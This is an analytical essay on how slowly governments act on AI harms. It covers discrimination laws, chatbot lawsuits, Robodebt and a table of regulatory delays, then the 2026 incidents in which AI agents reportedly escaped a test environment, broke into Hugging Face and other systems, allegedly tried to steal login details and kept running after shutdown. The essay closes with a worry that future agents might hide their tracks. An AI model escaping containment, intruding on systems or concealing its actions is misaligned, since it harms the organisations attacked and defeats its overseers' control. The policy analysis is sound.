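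Colorado retreated further, dropping a duty to prevent AI discrimination before it took effect. In 2024 it became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which required organizations using AI for important decisions to take steps to prevent discrimination. The law was due to apply from June 30, 2026, but Musk's company xAI challenged it, and a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27. In May the governor signed a replacement that mainly requires notice to the people affected, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The new law starts on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's case delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups had already asked for more time by the autumn.

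Laws in other states are already in force. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment since January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026). Connecticut's law has applied since October 1 and requires employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

The federal government could override all of these laws. A draft bill by one Republican and one Democratic member of Congress would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has opposed every such federal attempt since December 2025, and the dispute was still unresolved in late November 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President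 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) shows.

### Chatbots and children

Lawmakers moved faster on chatbots. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots. Laws on AI companions took effect in New York in November 2025 and in California in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

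On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, fed users' delusions and coached people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT discouraged some teenagers from confiding in their parents (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it already has protections for children and wants rules for the whole industry. The states seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

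No court has tested these allegations. A lawsuit does not itself bind a company, but it can lead to a binding settlement. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta over harm to young users, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. The settlement came about three years after the first suits and five years after the leak of Meta's internal research on Instagram and teenagers. Seven of the eight officials now suing OpenAI are Republicans, so pressure over AI's present harms no longer comes only from the political left.

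### Robodebt and the meaning of AI

Australia's Robodebt scheme is often listed among AI scandals, although its central calculation was simple averaging. From 2016 the government divided a welfare recipient's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one. Anyone with irregular work could appear to have hidden earnings. Hundreds of thousands of people received demands for money they did not owe. Newspapers were reporting false debts by December 2016, but the government defended the scheme until a court declared one such debt unlawful in November 2019. The government later repaid more than 700 million Australian dollars.

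The Dutch model learned from data, but Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) describes it as a small but important part of that scandal. Human officials imposed the ruinous repayments, and a more accurate model would not have made them less harsh.

Laws differ in which automated systems they cover. The EU's Act excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Colorado's new law covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output such as a score or a recommendation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summary. Robodebt would therefore probably fall outside the first law and inside the second. The scholars' argument rests on how officials treat people who tell them the computer is mistaken, and Robodebt is as good evidence of that as the Dutch case, though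 it is no evidence of what machine learning can get wrong.

### What the cases can support

"Slow and poorly enforced" describes most of this record more accurately than "ignored." Companies repaired a fault within months when outsiders had measured it and the repair was cheap. Binding measures usually took three to five years, and some let companies or employers decide for themselves whether the rules applied to them. This record still supports much of the scholars' argument.

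The differences between victims fit Whittaker's explanation. Children from every kind of family use chatbots, and laws followed in about a year, while the Rohingya have won nothing from Meta in court. But lawmakers may also have moved faster on chatbots because they had spent years fighting social media companies over children's safety. If so, institutions can learn from earlier harms. There are too few cases to tell the two explanations apart.

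These cases are also not a fair sample. They are famous because somebody sued, leaked documents or held an inquiry, which makes some response more likely. Harms that nobody noticed are missing, and so are problems that a company quietly fixed before they became news. These omissions bias the average delay in opposite directions, so it is a poor guide to AI incidents in general. A better study would draw incidents at random from a public database and follow each one for several years.

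Whether four years is slow also depends on the comparison. Britain first regulated asbestos dust in 1931 and did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. Four years is quick by that standard, and the delay may come from how governments work rather than from anything particular to AI. That would weaken the charge that governments have especially neglected AI harms, but it would still leave little reason to expect a fast response to a dangerous incident.

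Each delay in the table runs from the first prominent public account of the harm to the date the first binding measure aimed at it took effect. The starting points are debatable. For instance, counting from the discovery of the Dutch algorithm in 2019 would cut the Dutch delay to about two years.

| Harm | Who suffered | Public account | First binding measure | Delay | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
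| Face-analysis errors | Mainly darker-skinned women | Feb. 2018 | None specific; voluntary repairs | – | – |
| Dutch benefits model | Low-income and minority parents | Aug. 2017 | Fine, Dec. 2021 | 4 years 4 months | Yes, but a similar system ran until 2023 |
| Robodebt | Welfare recipients | Dec. 2016 | Court order, Nov. 2019 | 2 years 11 months | Yes, with repayments |
| Biased hiring software | Job applicants | Oct. 2018 | New York City law, July 2023 | 4 years 9 months | Weak |
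| False face matches in Detroit | Black residents | June 2020 | Settlement, June 2024 | 4 years | Under court supervision |
| Hatred on Facebook, Myanmar | Rohingya | 2014 | None known | – | – |
| Hatred on Facebook, Ethiopia | Tigrayans and others | Oct. 2021 | None known; Kenyan case allowed to proceed | – | – |
| Chatbots and self-harm | Children and vulnerable adults | Oct. 2024 | New York law, Nov. 2025 | 1 year 1 month | Too early to judge |

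## Whether a sudden incident is treated differently

Most of the harms in that record built up slowly and out of sight. A rejected job applicant usually can't tell that software was responsible, and neither can a reporter until someone has collected many such cases. Most of the victims had little money or influence, so officials could keep them waiting at little risk to themselves. If advanced AI caused a serious accident, the public might hear of it the same day, investigators might trace it to one company, and the victims might include bankers, generals and ministers. In that case, the slow response to a biased benefits system would be a poor guide to what governments would do.

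Political scientists call such accidents *focusing events*. As Thomas Birkland defined it in *After Disaster* (1997), a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and concentrates the harm on a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public also learn of it at almost the same time. This last condition matters because officials and companies who hear of a problem first can play it down or settle it quietly, and an oil spill doesn't give them time to do so. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing over liability for oil spills for more than a decade. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill, while binding measures on AI's present harms usually took three to five years.

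Few of those harms fit Birkland's definition. Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit was sudden, but the police knew about it five months before the public did, and the Dutch tax authority knew about its case years before. The expulsion of the Rohingya is a harder case for the objection. It was sudden, people around the world saw it, and it harmed one people, yet no binding measure against Facebook followed. The company's share of the blame was hard to isolate, and the victims were refugees. Suddenness alone is evidently not enough. Birkland also found that a focusing event achieves more when organized groups are ready to use it, as environmental campaigners were in 1989.

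### The dispute over pandemics and reactors

AI safety researchers debated the same question in 2022 on LessWrong, an internet forum where many of them write. They had no serious AI accident to study, so they used other disasters as evidence.

In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, the pseudonymous contributor lc (2022) pointed to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The accident did not conclusively kill anyone, but by lc's account it allowed campaigners to win rules so costly that new American reactors stopped making economic sense. lc argued that people tend to see a pandemic as an act of nature, whereas an accident at an AI laboratory would give them a company to blame, and politicians would then compete to condemn it. lc did not expect the politicians to act wisely, and compared the likely response to the one after September 11, 2001, which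 included new security agencies and "a war in the wrong country".

Three Mile Island is weaker evidence than it looks that sudden incidents are treated differently. American utilities had been canceling reactors since the mid-1970s because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly, so the accident sped up a decline that had already begun. One commenter replied to lc that military nuclear programs had largely escaped regulation. Another agreed that a large AI disaster would bring strong rules but feared that a small one, which is more likely, would not.

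That October, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drew the opposite lesson from COVID-19 in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (posting as So8res, 2022). His example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses deadlier or more infectious to study them. Scientists still dispute whether the pandemic began in a laboratory. *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), part of the website for a book that Soares co-wrote, argues that even a remote chance of a laboratory origin should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. Soares thought a ban should also have been fairly easy, since little stood in its way beyond a few researchers who found the work interesting, whereas enormous commercial interests favor rushing ahead with AI. He reasoned that if governments failed to ban this research after millions of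 deaths, they would not manage the harder task of restraining AI.

Soares fears superintelligence, which several of the ethics scholars think is a fantasy, but he reasons as they do, predicting another failure to act from a documented one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, replied that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, because it is "big and diverse and crazy". COVID-19 was a single example, and he suggested that some hope remained, perhaps 10 percent. A commenter called Mau pointed to nuclear weapons, which many states had strong reasons to want but few acquired. Limiting their spread must have been harder than banning an obscure branch of virology. Someone else objected that both superpowers had wanted to stop that spread and could pressure smaller states. AI is a less promising case, since it is profitable and the strongest countries want more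 of it.

Kokotajlo's reply weakens Soares's conclusion but doesn't refute it, since failure at an easy task is still some evidence about a hard one, as Mau conceded. Governments had also taken some action. The United States suspended funding for some of this research in 2014 and later let the suspension lapse. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that by August 2025 the country seemed inclined to stop funding such work again. That was five years after the pandemic began, and other countries had done little to coordinate with the United States.

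In a comment on Soares's post, Evan Hubinger, now the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that a warning shot might at least change the behavior of AI companies that already took the risk seriously. He gave OpenAI as an example.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment during an evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform more than 18 million developers use to share AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar events involving their own agents.

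Hugging Face made the break-in public on July 16, saying that an AI system it could not identify had attacked it, and OpenAI admitted on July 21 that the system was its own, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack on Hugging Face. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, assembled a timeline from the company's disclosures. On May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using the internet in ways the rules did not allow, but did not shut it down. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but staff advised that the evaluation could continue. Another alert followed on July 5. OpenAI took some precautions and resumed the work on July 7, and the attack began within days. The company shut down the research models on July 23 but found one still running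 on July 29.

The break-in meets most of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden and rare, it hit an identifiable victim, and it showed that greater harm was possible. But OpenAI had seen the first sign eight weeks before it told the public. Nobody died, and most people's lives went on as before, so this is a much milder test than the disaster described in the objection. One common explanation for neglect, that victims struggle to get a hearing, does not apply here because the victim was a well-known technology company.

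Outsiders also exposed some of the later incidents. According to Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, OpenAI acknowledged in September that its agents had hacked a German wiki, after Reuters had reported it. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had reached RubyGems, a large public library of code. The researchers who discovered that episode said the agents had tried to steal login details, while OpenAI called their actions "benign".

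To its credit, OpenAI brought in independent researchers, including some from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the researchers' 91-page report did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs would be enough. They also note that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Whittaker had argued three years earlier that warnings only work if the people who give them are safe.

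Hubinger hoped that companies would respond, and the results have been mixed. In its safety framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model with "critical" hacking abilities until adequate safeguards were in place. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, published later that July, reported that AI safety experts thought the Hugging Face attack met that description. OpenAI did not answer when Platformer asked whether it agreed, but it told Fortune that it was conducting a "thorough review".

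### What officials did

American politicians first responded with a proposed bill and a set of safety standards. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI research until the country had a strict safety regime and direct the government to seek international treaties, according to Phillips (2026) in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the safety standards at the White House. The standards are voluntary, according to Goodman (2026) in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*.

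Investigators have legal powers that those standards lack. By early November, Nguyen and colleagues had listed inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, attorneys general in several states, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. California's attorney general has served a subpoena, which forces a company to hand over evidence but does not restrict what it may build or test.

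Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the European Commission's AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

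| Date | Response | Does it bind AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Early Sept. 2026 | Sanders and Casar's plan to ban superintelligence | No, a proposal |
| Sept. 29, 2026 | White House safety standards | No, voluntary |
| Sept. 30, 2026 (press report) | FTC inquiry | Not yet |
| Oct. 14, 2026 (press report) | European Commission's requests for information | No, they seek evidence |
| By Nov. 3, 2026 | Senate subcommittee inquiry | No |
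| By Nov. 3, 2026 | State attorneys general's inquiries | Not yet; California's subpoena compels evidence |
| Dec. 2026 or Jan. 2027 (expected) | European Commission's formal investigations | Not yet; fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales are possible |

Officials took up this incident much sooner than most of the earlier harms, as the objection predicts. But four and a half months after OpenAI's admission, none of these responses limits what an AI company may do. It is too early to call that a failure. The fastest binding measure on the earlier harms, New York's law on AI companions, took 13 months, and the Oil Pollution Act took 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill. An enforceable American or European measure by December 2027 would match that second pace. If officials have produced only reports and promises by then, the scholars' forecast will have held up in a test that its critics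 chose.

The Commission has an advantage over the Americans because it didn't need to write a new law. Its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, twelve days after OpenAI's admission. It is uncertain whether the Act covers this case, since it exempts research and the companies were testing their models. Lawyers disagree, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg's sources thought the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the exemption applies, the Act will not cover a dangerous system during testing, when its developer knows least about it.

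### Rival readings

Gebru alleged regulatory capture on Democracy Now! two days after the White House signing, and she wants officials to apply existing liability law instead. Lennard (2026) was similarly suspicious in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* when Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown earlier in September.

Nguyen and colleagues explain how existing law could apply. Two of the four are former chief technologists of federal consumer protection agencies. They object to the word "rogue", which AI companies and many officials have used for the agents, because it directs investigators to the machine's behavior and away from the managers' decisions. This matters because a negligence claim generally depends on whether a company took reasonable care to prevent harm it could have foreseen, so the alerts in May, June and July are important evidence.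 If the agents seem to have acted unforeseeably and on their own, the company has a defense.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, blames neglect of "very basic engineering practices". In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she adds that talk of autonomy helps OpenAI by excusing the company and making its models look extremely powerful. The journalist Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, similarly argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that commentators panicked because they trusted the industry's account. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth took the event seriously, accepting that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things", but called a popular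 retelling about secret AI civilizations dangerously misleading.

Bender and Hanna had been making the argument about language for months. In February, *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype* (Muldowney, Hanna and Bender, 2026) ridiculed the idea that agents on a social network for bots were plotting against humanity. In May, their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) criticized Sanders for hosting a panel on existential risk. They did not soften their criticism after the summer. The description of their November episode, *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, 2026), accuses leading Democrats of moving closer to the technology industry and "AI safety" grifters. Both episodes focus on politicians' response to AI, not on the break-in.

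Other writers on the left think this attitude repeats the mistake the ethics scholars complain about. Futrelle, writing in The Nation, compares the disclosures to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one should suspect there are more. Phillips, in the socialist magazine Jacobin, recalls that the fable of the boy who cried wolf ends with a real wolf. Phillips concedes that the industry has a history of hype but points out that many people who want stronger precautions are independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers. Dismissing their warnings because executives say similar things would mean judging the warnings by who else repeats them.

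The two sides are closer on the facts than their language suggests. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. Perhaps a more careful company would have controlled them, but OpenAI did not, and it found a model still running six days after the shutdown. Platformer sensibly points out that companies can be responsible for models they don't fully control. Gebru calls these systems "faulty" and "unreliable", which is fair, but they were capable enough to break into a major technology company when nobody had told them to, and that counts against a purely dismissive view of what AI can do.

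The disagreement is over the remedy. Liability works for a break-in because a court can estimate the damage and OpenAI can pay for it, and the threat of a large award may make other companies more careful. It works much less well for a catastrophe, since no company could compensate for millions of deaths. Relying on existing law is therefore reasonable for people who expect only more incidents like this one, but anyone who expects something far worse needs rules that apply before the harm occurs.

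Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, anticipated part of this dispute in a comment on Soares's post in 2022. He guessed that people would explain away a warning shot by saying that "this company's CEO was evil" and that the incident showed nothing about AI in general. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta make that explanation harder to defend, though three companies in the same race may all have skipped the same precautions.

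Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind the independent report, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", in a passage that Futrelle quotes. The figure is a personal impression. She was also not sure that the world would get "such a clear warning shot before it's too late" again. These agents left behind tens of thousands of messages that recorded what they had done, but later ones might hide their tracks, and companies might conceal what they find. If she is right, future incidents may be as hard to see and trace as the present harms that the objection contrasts them with.
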